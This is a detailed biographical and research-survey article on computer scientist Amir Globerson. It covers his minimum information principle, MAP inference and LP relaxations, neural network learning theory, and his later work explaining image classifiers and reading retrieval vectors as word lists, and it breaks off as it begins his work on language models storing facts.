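# Amir Globerson: career and research, from machine learning theory to language model internals

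## Who is Amir Globerson, and how was he trained?

Amir Globerson is a professor of computer science at Tel Aviv University and a research scientist at Google in Tel Aviv. He works on machine learning, the study of programs that improve at a task by learning from data. Many readers know him for his research on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He has co-written papers that trace how these models retrieve a fact or answer a question that requires linking two facts.

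He came to that subject late. Much of his earlier work was on graphical models, which represent many uncertain quantities as a network whose links show which of them depend directly on each other. He also worked on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple numerical units with adjustable connections, and on learning theory, the mathematics of when a program that fits its training data will also do well on new data. He studied the brain before he worked on any of these topics.

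### Education and posts

According to his Google Research staff biography, *Amir Globerson*, he earned a BSc in computer science and physics from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1997 and a PhD in computational neuroscience there in 2006. Computational neuroscience uses mathematics and computer models to study how nervous systems process information.

His official biographies do not name his doctoral supervisors, but his papers from the time suggest they were Naftali Tishby, who applied information theory to learning and to the brain, and the neurophysiologist Eilon Vaadia. A Hebrew University departmental list, *Selected Publications in Neural and Cognitive Computation*, includes a June 2001 manuscript by Globerson, Tishby, Vaadia and two others. Both men also co-authored a neuroscience paper with him in 2009.

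After his doctorate, Globerson was a postdoc at the University of Toronto and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was a Rothschild fellow. His host at MIT was almost certainly Tommi Jaakkola, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Jaakkola's homepage lists Globerson among his former students and postdocs, and since Globerson's PhD came from Jerusalem, he must have been a postdoc. The two also published together on graphical models. The biographies do not mention whom he worked with in Toronto.

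He joined the computer science faculty of the Hebrew University in 2008 and moved to Tel Aviv University in 2015. He spent part of 2015 as a visiting scientist at Google in Mountain View, California. Since 2017 he has been a research scientist at Google's Tel Aviv office.

Globerson appears to hold both posts as of late 2026, though the evidence for Google is stronger. Google Research still lists him and credits him with papers at two 2026 conferences. Both papers are about simulated users, which are language models that play a customer so that developers can test a conversational system without recruiting people. Tel Aviv University's profiles of him are undated but describe him as a current professor.

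### The minimum information principle

The main idea to come out of his doctoral years is the minimum information principle. It addresses a practical difficulty in neuroscience. An experimenter presents a stimulus to an animal, records which nerve cells fire, and wants to know how much their activity reveals about the stimulus. The usual yardstick is mutual information, a measure, in bits, of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. For a response R and a stimulus S the formula is

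I(R;S) = Σ p(r,s) log₂ ( p(r,s) / (p(r) p(s)) )

where the sum runs over every pairing of a response with a stimulus. The result is zero if the response is independent of the stimulus. It is one bit if the response settles which of two equally likely stimuli the animal saw.

The difficulty is p(r,s), the joint distribution. For a group of cells, r is the pattern of firing and silence across the whole group, and thirty cells have more than a billion possible patterns. No experiment runs long enough to estimate the probability of each. Experimenters can measure simpler quantities, such as how often each cell fires under each stimulus or how often a particular pair of cells fires together.

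Globerson proposed considering every joint distribution that matches the measured statistics and reporting the lowest mutual information that any of these distributions has. This value is a guaranteed lower bound on the information in the real population of cells, because that population produced the statistics and its own joint distribution is therefore one of those considered.

For example, suppose a light appears on the left or right with equal probability. An experimenter records neuron A on Monday and neuron B on Tuesday, and finds that each fires on three quarters of the trials with the light on the right and one quarter of those with the light on the left. Each neuron alone carries 0.19 bits of information about the side. The experimenter never recorded both neurons at once, so the recordings don't show how they fire together. Here are three of the possibilities that match the recordings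 exactly.

| How the pair behaves | Light | Both fire | Only A | Only B | Neither | Information in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | Right | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.19 bits |
| | Left | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | |
| Each fires independently, given the light | Right | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 0.33 bits |
| | Left | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 | |
| Coordination changes with the light | Right | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.66 bits |
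| | Left | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | |

If neuron B copies neuron A, the pair carries only as much information as A alone. The pair cannot carry less than that, because anyone who observes both neurons also observes A. The minimum is therefore 0.19 bits, and the experimenter can report it without knowing how the cells interact.

The minimum can exceed the information carried by the best single cell. For example, with four equally likely stimuli, numbered one to four, neuron A might fire only for one and two, and neuron B only for one and three. Each cell alone carries one bit. Since neither cell's response varies for a given stimulus, the separate recordings completely determine the joint behaviour, and the minimum is two bits. The method's result depends on how far the measured statistics restrict the possible joint behaviour.

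The older and better-known way to fill in missing knowledge is the maximum entropy principle, which picks the most random distribution that fits the measurements. In the two-neuron case with the light, that is the middle arrangement, independent firing, which gives 0.33 bits. This is a reasonable guess, but it is too high if B copies A and too low if the cells coordinate. The minimum is never too high, but it may be far too low. For a pair that actually carried 0.66 bits, it would be less than a third of the true value.

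### From classification to the neural code

The mathematics first appeared in *The Minimum Information Principle for Discriminative Learning*, a paper Globerson and Tishby (2012) had presented at the 2004 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The paper applied the principle to a different problem, classification, which is the task of predicting a label y from an observation x. The label corresponds to the stimulus and the observation to the neural response. The measurements are the average values of chosen features φ(x) within each class and the frequency of each class.

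Among all distributions that match these measurements, the one with the least mutual information has the form

p(x|y) = p(x) exp( ψ(y)·φ(x) + γ(y) )

The weights ψ(y) are chosen so that the averages match their required values, and γ(y) makes the probabilities sum to one. Finding this distribution is a convex problem, so there are no false minima in which an algorithm could get stuck. The formula can't be evaluated directly, because p(x) on the right-hand side depends on the answer. Globerson and Tishby therefore solve it in rounds, starting from a random guess for p(x). For each class, they find the distribution with the required averages that is closest to the guess. They then average these distributions, weighted by class frequency, to get a new guess, and repeat. In their experiments, fewer than fifty rounds were enough. If x has too many possible values to list, they use random sampling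 instead of the full calculation.

They give two reasons besides the lower bound for a classifier to assume the least informative distribution that fits the measurements. One comes from game theory. A forecaster commits to a rule for predicting the label, and an adversary then chooses any distribution that fits the measurements. The forecaster's penalty grows as the probability given to the true label shrinks. The minimum information rule minimizes the worst possible average penalty, provided the solution gives every possible x nonzero probability.

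The other reason is a counting argument. If long sequences of observations are drawn at random, the share that has mutual information I with the labels shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −nI, where n is the length. Nearly all the sequences that fit the measurements will then have information close to the minimum, which would make the minimum a good estimate as well as a lower bound. For nerve cells, this argument seems weaker than the one based on the lower bound, since nobody expects the brain's wiring to have evolved through random draws.

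Globerson and Tishby compared minimum information with maximum entropy when the class frequencies and the averages within each class are known, but the overall distribution of x is not. In this case, maximum entropy builds a separate model for each class, so new data about one class don't change the models of the others. Under minimum information, the classes share the factor p(x), so a change in one affects them all. Globerson and Tishby considered this more suitable for telling classes apart, and reported that their classifiers outperformed the corresponding maximum entropy models. When the distribution of x is also known, the two principles give the same result.

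The paper also uses the minimum information to derive a limit on error. With two classes, the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most half of H(Y) − I, where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and I is the minimum information. The limit requires no assumption about the form of the true distribution, but it can be loose. In the two-neuron example it is 41 per cent, while someone who watched a single neuron and guessed "right" whenever it fired would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time. The limit also assumes that the measured averages are exact. Averages from a finite sample are slightly off, so the true distribution may lie just outside the set, and the guarantee needs a statistical margin.

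Three years after his doctorate, Globerson published the application to neurons with Stark and colleagues in *The minimum information principle and its application to neural code analysis* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2009). They asked how much information a given property of a neural population's activity carries about a set of stimuli. The property might be the responses of single cells, or of pairs, in a large population. Their answer was the least information carried by any hypothetical population with that property. A population that carries more must have some further mechanism at work, so the minimum isolates what the property contributes by itself.

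This gives a way to look for cooperation between cells. An analyst first computes the minimum from single-cell statistics, then recomputes it with pairwise statistics added. The extra measurements rule out some candidate populations, so the minimum can only rise or stay the same. If it rises, the pairwise statistics guarantee information that the single-cell statistics did not. Globerson and colleagues report that the framework works for large populations and reveals properties of the neural code that other information-theoretic methods miss.

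Other neuroscientists also applied the principle. *Minimal Models of Multidimensional Computations* used it to find out which statistics of the input a single neuron's output encodes. The logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve that links input to the probability of firing, is a special case of the minimum information solution when the neuron's average firing rate is held fixed.

### Awards and service

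Globerson's papers have won five awards: two at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), two at UAI and one at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where another paper was runner-up for best paper. An older Tel Aviv University profile, *Prof. Amir Globerson*, has the same count. It lists him as an associate professor and includes nothing later than 2015, so the awards probably all predate his work on language models.

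He has been an associate editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and associate editor in chief of the *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Google's biography lists both roles as current, but a more recent Tel Aviv University profile, also titled *Prof. Amir Globerson*, lists them as past. The university profile is more likely to be right, since it includes appointments that Google's text lacks. He was program co-chair of UAI in 2018, general co-chair in 2019, when the conference was held in Tel Aviv, and associate program chair of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. His funders include Israeli, binational and corporate organizations, and he received a European Research Council consolidator grant in 2019.

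The Dan David Prize's directory page *Prof. Amir Globerson* lists him with the year 2020 and the field "Artificial Intelligence", most likely because he helped judge the nominations. Scholars in each field reviewed them, and the prize's *Molecular Medicine*, a page on its past review committees, lists a professor from Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik School of Computer Science, Globerson's own department, on the artificial intelligence panel. The laureates in that field were Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amnon Shashua of the Hebrew University, according to Tel Aviv University's *Who are the 2020 Dan David Prize laureates?* (2020).

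He has also led a research group at Tel Aviv University that studies why deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, works as well as it does. Tel Aviv University's *The Center for Theory of Deep Learning* lists nine members from computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics, including Yishay Mansour, Nadav Cohen and Raja Giryes. The center aims to bring these departments together on questions that none had settled alone. In February 2023, its members took their graduate students on a two-day retreat in Zikhron Yaakov.

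## What did he contribute to graphical models and learning theory?

After his doctorate, Globerson did much of his work on MAP inference, finding the most probable joint setting of the variables in a graphical model. From 2017 he also published a series of theorems about why neural networks learn as well as they do. MAP inference and training neural networks are both intractable in the worst case, but fairly simple methods often solve the cases that come up in practice. Much of this research tries to exploit or explain that fact.

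### MAP inference and its relaxation

Consider a program that separates a horse from the background of a photograph. It has one yes-or-no variable per pixel. The pixel's colour makes one answer more plausible than the other, and neighbouring pixels of similar colour probably share an answer. A graphical model expresses both kinds of evidence as scores, and the total for a complete setting x is

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

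The first sum runs over single variables and the second over linked pairs. The setting with the highest total is the most probable one.

Checking every setting is impractical, since a hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ possible settings. If the links form a tree, a program can find the best setting quickly by working inward from the branches. This method fails when the links form loops, and the general problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

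A linear programming (LP) relaxation is an easier version of the problem that allows fractional answers. Each variable gets a weight μᵢ(xᵢ) for each of its values, and each linked pair gets a weight μᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each combination of values. The relaxation looks for the weights with the highest weighted score, subject to

μ ≥ 0,  Σ over xᵢ of μᵢ(xᵢ) = 1,  Σ over xⱼ of μᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = μᵢ(xᵢ)

The last condition, called the consistency constraint, makes the weights of a pair add up to the weights of each of its members. Every actual setting satisfies these conditions with weights of zero and one, so the relaxed optimum is never below the true one. If the relaxed solution contains only zeros and ones, it is the exact answer.

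The relaxation can also be wrong. Sontag, Choe and Li give a small example in *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference*. Three yes-or-no variables form a triangle, and each pair that differs earns one point. At least two of the three must match, so the best possible score is 2. But the relaxation can give each variable a weight of one half on yes and one half on no, and each pair a weight of one half on yes-no and one half on no-yes. These weights satisfy all the constraints and score 3, because each pair has all its weight on values that differ. The constraints allow this because they check each pair's weights only against those of its own two variables, never all three variables together.

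### Lowering the bound with messages

Even the relaxation can be slow to solve, because general-purpose LP software ignores the structure of the network. An older method, max-product, uses that structure by passing messages along the links, but it may never converge on an answer. In 2007, while Globerson was at MIT, he and Jaakkola presented a variant that always converges, called Max Product Linear Programming (MPLP), in *Fixing Max-Product*.

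MPLP first splits each link's score between the two variables it connects. Each variable's local score combines its shares from all its links. The sum of the highest local scores is an upper bound on the best score of any complete setting, because the local maxima may contradict one another. Moving part of a link's score from one variable to the other can change this bound, but not the score of any complete setting. The lowest bound that any split can reach equals the optimum of the LP relaxation.

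The algorithm searches for that division one link at a time, with everything else held fixed. For the link between i and j, let a(xᵢ) be what variable i receives from its other links for each of its values, and b(xⱼ) the same for j. The new message to i is

λⱼᵢ(xᵢ) = −½ a(xᵢ) + ½ max over xⱼ of [ b(xⱼ) + θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

and the message to j has the same form with the roles exchanged. In effect, the update adds up a, b and the link's score for every combination of values, then splits the total equally between the two ends.

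For example, suppose two variables each receive one point from elsewhere for the value yes, and the link between them adds two points if their values differ. Each end starts with half of the link's score. The best local score at either end is then 2, with one point for yes and one for assuming that the other variable is no. These scores add up to a bound of 4, but both ends cannot reach 2 at once, because each must be yes while the other is no. The best joint score is 3, with one yes and one no. After the update, each end has a maximum of 1.5, which lowers the bound to 3. An update can never raise the bound, because the best joint score is at most the sum of the separate best scores.

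Globerson and Jaakkola proved that if their message-passing method ends with a single best value for every variable, those values are the exact MAP solution. When all variables are binary, the final messages also give a solution of the LP relaxation, even if some values tie. The method has no step sizes or other settings to tune.

With three or more values per variable, MPLP can stop too early. The bound is a sum of maxima, so its graph over the messages is made of flat faces that meet at creases. At a crease, adjusting any one link may not improve the bound, even though adjusting several at once would. This seems to have been a minor problem in practice. On 100 random grids of ten by ten variables with five values each, MPLP's results differed from an LP solver's by at most one part in a thousand. Ordinary max-product converged on 58 per cent of the grids and on 11 per cent of a set of protein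 design problems.

Those experiments used a second version of MPLP, which updates all the links of one variable together. Its published formula contained an error, which Sontag, Globerson and Jaakkola later corrected in *Introduction to Dual Decomposition for Inference*. In their test on a grid, the corrected version was somewhat faster than the link-by-link version. To remedy early stopping, they suggested running MPLP first, then switching to a slower method that is guaranteed to reach the optimum. Globerson also worked with Talya Meltzer and Yair Weiss of the Hebrew University on *Convergent message passing algorithms* (2012, first presented in 2009), a common account of this family of algorithms.

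### Closing the gap in the triangle

MPLP cannot lower the bound for the triangle below 3, the lowest value that the relaxation allows. A lower bound requires stricter constraints. *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* (Sontag, Meltzer and colleagues, 2012), from the 2008 UAI conference, showed how to tighten the constraints while keeping the computation manageable. David Sontag, then a graduate student at MIT, wrote it with Meltzer, Globerson, Jaakkola and Weiss.

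The new constraint adds weights for all eight joint settings of the three variables and requires the weights of each pair to follow from them. Six of the eight settings have exactly two differing pairs, and the other two have none. Any weighted average of these counts is at most 2, so the bound falls from 3 to 2, the true optimum.

Adding this constraint for every triangle in a large network would take far too much computation. In the protein problems, a variable has around 100 values, so a single triangle has a million joint settings. Sontag and colleagues therefore add triangles only where they help. For each candidate, the algorithm adds up the highest current scores of the three links taken separately, then subtracts the highest score the three can reach together. Adding the triangle is guaranteed to lower the bound by at least this difference, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in the example. The algorithm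 adds the triangle with the largest guaranteed drop, resumes message passing from where it left off, and stops once it finds a real setting whose score equals the bound.

They tested this on 97 protein design problems, in which the task is to choose amino acids that make a given three-dimensional shape as stable as possible. The standard relaxation had solved two of them. The new method solved 96 and ran out of memory on the largest protein. The median solved problem needed 145 triangles, which is very few for networks of this size. The average running time was 9.7 hours, and the longest was 11 days. The solutions are optimal only for the model's approximate energy function, so the proteins might not work in a laboratory.

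The method needs a list of candidate triangles or other short loops, and some networks have few of these. Sontag, Choe and Li later addressed this with a fast search for longer loops. They also proved that finding the best loop by the 2008 criterion is NP-hard when variables have more than two values.

Globerson also worked on learning the scores θ from labelled examples, often with Ofer Meshi of the Hebrew University. Learning normally requires solving many inference problems. In *More data means less inference*, Sontag, Meshi and colleagues found that learning can skip this step if the training examples are varied enough, and that their shortcut approached the accuracy of exact methods on large training sets.

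### Why is inference often easier than the theory predicts?

The protein results fit a wider pattern in which problems that are NP-hard in general can be solved in practice. Globerson and colleagues tried to explain this for images in *How Hard is Inference for Structured Prediction?* (2015). His co-authors included Sontag, again, and Tim Roughgarden, a theoretical computer scientist then at Stanford.

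Their model is a grid of N pixels, each with a true yes-or-no label. For every pair of neighbours, the program receives a report on whether their labels match, and this report is wrong with probability p. It also receives a report on each pixel's own label, which is wrong with probability q. All errors are independent. The interesting case is when p is small and q is close to one half, because the reports on single pixels then reveal little and the program must rely on the reports about pairs.

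The algorithm first finds the labelling that agrees with as many neighbour reports as possible, without using the reports on single pixels. On a grid, this takes polynomial time. Swapping every yes and no gives a second labelling that agrees with the neighbour reports equally well, so the algorithm then picks whichever of the two agrees with more of the single-pixel reports.

The expected number of wrong labels is at most a constant times p²N, where p is the probability that a report is wrong and N is the number of pixels. If the first step mislabels a connected patch of pixels, flipping the patch would reverse the labelling's agreement with every report on its boundary. The labelling already agrees with as many reports as possible, so at least half of those on the boundary must be wrong. Away from the edge of the image, even a single-pixel patch has four neighbours, so at least two reports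 must be wrong, which has a probability of the order of p². With p at one per cent, the bound is roughly 800 pixels in a million.

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Even a program that knew the true labels on all the black squares of a chessboard pattern would sometimes face a white square where two reports favored one label and two favored the other, leaving it with only the unreliable single-pixel report. The achievable error also depends on the shape of the network. The 2014 preprint, *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction*, contrasts the grid with a single long chain, where one wrong report can flip every label beyond it and no algorithm keeps the error small.

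The algorithm finds a labelling that is nearly as accurate as any method could achieve, but it differs from the MAP solution, so the algorithm does not solve the NP-hard problem. Globerson and colleagues also estimated the noise in a real model for outlining horses and got p = 0.03 and q = 0.2, which is roughly the pattern the theory assumes. On two test images, MPLP found the provably exact MAP solution, with under two per cent of pixels wrong. This evidence is suggestive, but the theorem covers only two labels and small p, and the algorithm wastes information when the single-pixel reports are reliable. *Approximate Inference in Structured Instances with Noisy Categorical Observations* (2019), by other researchers, studied more than two labels and found that on trees the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

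### Why does training a neural network work?

Researchers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In principle, it can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Globerson and Alon Brutzkus, also at Tel Aviv University, studied when gradient descent succeeds.

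Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, analysed a very small convolutional network, the type common in image recognition. It cuts the input into k separate pieces x[1] to x[k], applies the same filter w to each, sets negative results to zero and takes the average:

f(x; w) = (1/k) Σ max{0, w·x[i]}

The task is to recover a hidden filter w* of the same form that produces the correct outputs. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that this task is NP-complete if the inputs can follow any distribution. But if the inputs are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, gradient descent from a random start reaches the global optimum in polynomial time with high probability.

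The Gaussian assumption makes the problem symmetric, so the average error depends only on the length of w and its angle to w*, however many numbers the filter contains. Unless w and w* point in exactly opposite directions, each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of w* to the current filter, so the filter keeps turning toward w*.

The theorem assumes unlimited, noise-free data, a network of exactly the right form, and independent Gaussian inputs, which real images do not resemble. It also requires that the pieces of input not overlap. When they do, as in most convolutional networks, bad local minima appear even with Gaussian inputs. In the paper's experiments, restarting from several random points often avoided these minima.

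An overparameterised network has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit its training data, so it can fit them in many ways, some of which fail badly on new examples. In *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017), Brutzkus, Globerson, and Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University gave conditions under which training avoids solutions that fail on new examples. The paper appeared at a conference in 2018.

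They assumed that a flat boundary separates the two classes with some room to spare. The network has one hidden layer of any size, and its units are leaky ReLUs, which pass positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones by a factor α. Training adjusts only the first layer, one example at a time, with step size η. The output weights stay fixed, and both they and the starting weights are smaller in larger networks. Under these conditions training reaches zero loss after at most

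M = ‖w*‖²/α² + O( ‖w*‖² / min{η, √η} )

updates that change anything. Here w* describes the separating boundary, and its length grows as the room between the classes shrinks. The number of neurons does not appear in the formula.

The proof adapts a classic argument about the perceptron, a single-neuron classifier. The overlap between the weights and a perfect solution grows at least in proportion to the number of updates, while the length of the weights grows only with the square root of that number. The overlap cannot keep outgrowing the length, so the number of updates must be finite.

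This also limits the error on new data. The final network depends only on its starting weights and the examples that caused an update, so the remaining examples, all of which it classifies correctly, serve as test data. With n examples, the error rate is at most 8M log(n/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. If M is 100, a million examples guarantee an error below about 1.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, regardless of the network's size. Brutzkus and colleagues showed that large networks of this kind also have zero-loss solutions that overfit, so the guarantee comes from the training method rather than from a limit on what the network can represent.

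The theorem's main weakness is that it covers only data with a flat boundary between classes, which a perceptron can already separate. It therefore shows that excess size does no harm on a task that doesn't need a neural network. The result also depends on the type of unit, because bad local minima return with ordinary ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input. Brutzkus and colleagues gave an example in which small networks probably get stuck and large ones probably do not.

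That example concerns fitting the training data. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018), which Brutzkus and Globerson presented at ICML in 2019, is about cases where extra size improves generalisation, or performance on examples outside the training set. Each input is a row of patches, and each patch is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is positive if any patch contains two equal numbers, (1, 1) or (−1, −1). With a single patch this is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard example of a task that no flat boundary can solve. Each neuron in the network scans all the patches and keeps its strongest response. Half of the neurons count toward a positive label and half against it.

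The analysis assumes that every positive training example contains all four possible patches. A network that detects only (1, 1) then fits the training data perfectly, but it misclassifies a new input whose only patch with equal entries is (−1, −1). Brutzkus and Globerson proved that a small network trained by gradient descent often learns only one of the two patterns, while a large network very probably learns both.

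The difference comes from the random starting weights. A neuron has a one-in-four chance of starting closest to any given pattern, so two neurons both miss it 56 per cent of the time, while a hundred neurons almost never all miss it. During training, neurons cluster around the patterns they started near, so the extra neurons mostly duplicate one another and add little capacity to overfit.

The mechanism is clear, but the setting is very artificial, with two-number patches and no mislabelled examples. The mechanism also depends on training data that don't distinguish between the two solutions. If (−1, −1) were the only equal pair in some training inputs, any network that fitted all the training data would have to detect that pair.

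### Longer sequences than those in training

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a summary of earlier items in a hidden state. People often run them on longer sequences than any in the training data. Standard theory does not cover this, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

In *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022), Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, including Globerson and Nadav Cohen, studied the simplest case, in which the correct output does not depend on past inputs. They proved that even with infinite training data, some recurrent networks fit the data perfectly but fail on longer sequences. For example, a network might output the current item plus the item from two steps earlier. Its output is correct on sequences of length two, which have no such earlier item, and the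 mistake appears only at the third step.

Under certain assumptions about the starting weights, gradient descent avoids such solutions and converges to a network that is correct at every length. As with the overparameterised classifiers, the outcome depends on the training method as well as the data. The memoryless case leaves out the main reason for using a recurrent network, which is memory.

ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Globerson, Amir*, includes three later papers on related questions, all with Cohen and Raja Giryes. The first, from 2023, is about overparameterised recurrent networks that learn low-dimensional state spaces, meaning they summarise the past in only a few numbers. The 2024 paper is about controllers that must handle starting conditions absent from training. The 2025 paper is about longer inputs for Mamba, a language model architecture that carries a running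 state as recurrent networks do.

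## How did Globerson come to study language model internals, and what has he said about AI?

Globerson began publishing on the inner workings of language models around the end of 2022. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he took up the subject, so this account is a reconstruction from the dates, subjects and co-authors of his papers. It starts with a European grant for a different purpose, helping computers make sense of whole scenes and texts.

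### The HOLI project

His 2019 European Research Council grant funded a project called Deep Learning for Holistic Inference (HOLI). The project had a budget of about €1.9 million and ran until January 2025, a year longer than planned.

The proposal, which appears on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, was about structured prediction. This covers any task whose answer has many parts that depend on one another, such as outlining a horse in a photograph. HOLI aimed at richer answers, where a program would work out which objects are in a photograph, what each is like and how they are related, for example that a man in a hat is riding a brown horse.

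An image has a vast number of possible interpretations, and Globerson wanted a top-down process that would choose one whose parts make sense together. A deep network would score each interpretation, replacing the simple sums he had used in graphical models. It would also have to handle answers of varying size, because the number of objects differs between photographs. The last part of the proposal was a theory of when such models can learn efficiently and generalise well, and his work on recurrent networks and longer sequences came out of it.

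He already knew some of his main collaborators. He had published with Gal Chechik since 2001, when both were working with Tishby. In 2018, the year before the grant, he and Chechik co-wrote a paper with Jonathan Berant, a language researcher at Tel Aviv University, on turning images into scene graphs, which are networks of objects and their relations. ML Anthology first lists Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, as his co-author in 2019.

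Labeling scene graphs by hand takes a lot of work. In a 2020 paper, Globerson, Berant, Chechik and colleagues avoided this by training a network on a simpler task with the graph as an intermediate step, so that it learned to produce graphs without being given any correct ones. Globerson also worked with Darrell and Chechik on a method for generating images from scene graphs. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, this method gave the best results of its time, particularly for images with many objects.

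The work on text also centred on entities, the people and things that a passage mentions. In 2021 Globerson, Berant, Ori Ram and others prepared a model for answering questions by taking passages in which a name or phrase occurs several times, hiding one occurrence and training the model to fill the gap from the others. This task resembles answering a question about the passage, so the model then needed far fewer human-written examples.

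In 2022, Globerson, Darrell, Amir Bar and others published a paper on a model they had trained to fill in missing parts of images. When given a finished example of a task, such as a photograph beside its outline, followed by a new photograph and a blank space, the model filled the blank with the new photograph's outline. According to CORDIS, the team had not expected this result. This ability is a visual form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. The following year, Globerson published on how language models do this.

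### Explaining an image classifier

He was also working on ways to explain models' decisions. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by Oran Lang, Globerson and colleagues at Google, introduced StylEx, a method for finding which visual features an image classifier relies on. StylEx alters one feature at a time and measures how the classifier's output changes. An older approach, the heatmap, highlights the important region of a picture, such as a cat's eye, but does not show whether the classifier relies on the eye's colour, its shape or the size of the pupil.

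It does this with an image generator whose internal settings tend to control separate visual features. An ordinary generator may fail to capture details that matter to the classifier, so during training Lang and colleagues gave theirs the classifier's output for each original image and penalised it if the classifier responded differently to the reconstruction. A search procedure then tries changing each setting on many images and keeps the one that shifts the classifier most towards a chosen class. It sets aside the images that this change explains and repeats the search on the rest.

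They tested whether a few features could account for the classifier's decisions by changing up to ten features in each of 1,000 images and counting how often the decision flipped.

| What the classifier judges | Flipped, ordinary generator | Flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
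| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The special training made almost no difference for faces but was essential for the eye images, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy-looking retinas. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes were rarely enough to flip the classification, though forty flipped it for 94 per cent of the images.

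People could also recognise the features. In a user study, participants saw two animations of one feature changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same feature. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These explanations describe the classifier and may not be true of the world. If a classifier has learned a bias from its training data, StylEx should reveal it, which is one of the method's intended uses. StylEx only compares inputs with outputs, so it does not examine the classifier's layers. Globerson's later work on language models also changes one thing and observes the result, but makes the change inside the model.

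### Reading a vector as a list of words

In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) looked directly at a model's internal numbers. Berant and Globerson were co-authors, and HOLI helped fund the work. The paper is about dense retrieval, a way of finding the passage that answers a question. One encoder turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for each passage. The program then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. These systems often worked well, but nobody could tell what the vectors represented.

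The encoders they studied began as language models trained to guess hidden words. The last component of such a model, its prediction head, converts a vector h into a probability for each word i in the vocabulary:

P(i) = exp( vᵢ·g(h) ) / Σⱼ exp( vⱼ·g(h) )

Here vᵢ is the stored vector for word i, and g is a transformation learned in the original training. The vocabulary actually consists of tokens, which may be parts of words. Training for retrieval changes the encoder but never uses the prediction head, so there was little reason to expect the head to still work with the encoder's new vectors. Ram and colleagues passed the retrieval vectors through the original head without further training and got readable lists of words.

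For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the top words included "justices", which the question does not contain, and "nine", which is the answer. The encoder in effect added useful search terms. The passage vectors gave high ranks to words people were likely to use when asking about the passage.

The lists showed that dense retrieval relies heavily on words shared by the question and the passage, although it is supposed to match meanings rather than words. In a standard set of questions, 63 per cent of the words that a question shared with its correct passage were among the top twenty for the question vector, and 53 per cent were among the top twenty for the passage vector. Before retrieval training, the figures were 16 and 8 per cent.

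Ram and colleagues also used the lists to suggest why these systems fail on some very simple questions. For example, DPR, a widely used retriever, missed a passage containing Michael Jack's birthplace when the question was where Michael Jack was born. The word "michael" ranked low in the passage's list, even though it was in the title. They called this "token amnesia" and found that searches failed more often when words shared by the question and the passage ranked low.

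Their remedy was to put the words back. For each word t, they computed a vector sₜ that the prediction head converts into t with high confidence. They then added a weighted average of these vectors to the original vector e:

e′ = e + λ · e_lex / ‖e_lex‖,  where e_lex = (1/n) Σ wₜ sₜ

The sum runs over the n words of the text, the weights wₜ are larger for rare words, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With the correction, DPR put a correct passage in its top twenty for 65.4 per cent of simple questions about named entities, up from 49.7 per cent. A stronger retriever improved from 57.6 to 68.5 per cent on the same questions, but by only one point on BEIR, a broad collection of search tasks.

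The gains are consistent with the diagnosis but do not quite prove it, because extra information about words might help even a system that had lost none. BM25, an old formula that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, still did better on the entity questions, at 71.4 per cent. It mattered more for Globerson's later research that internal vectors could be translated into words and that the translation exposed a fault that could be partly repaired.

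### Extracting facts, and the work with Mor Geva

Globerson also studied language models as stores of facts. In 2021, he, Berant and Adi Haviv trained a program to reword queries so that BERT, an early Google language model, was more likely to give the right fact. In *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen, Mor Geva, Berant and Globerson tried to write out the facts a model had stored about a subject.

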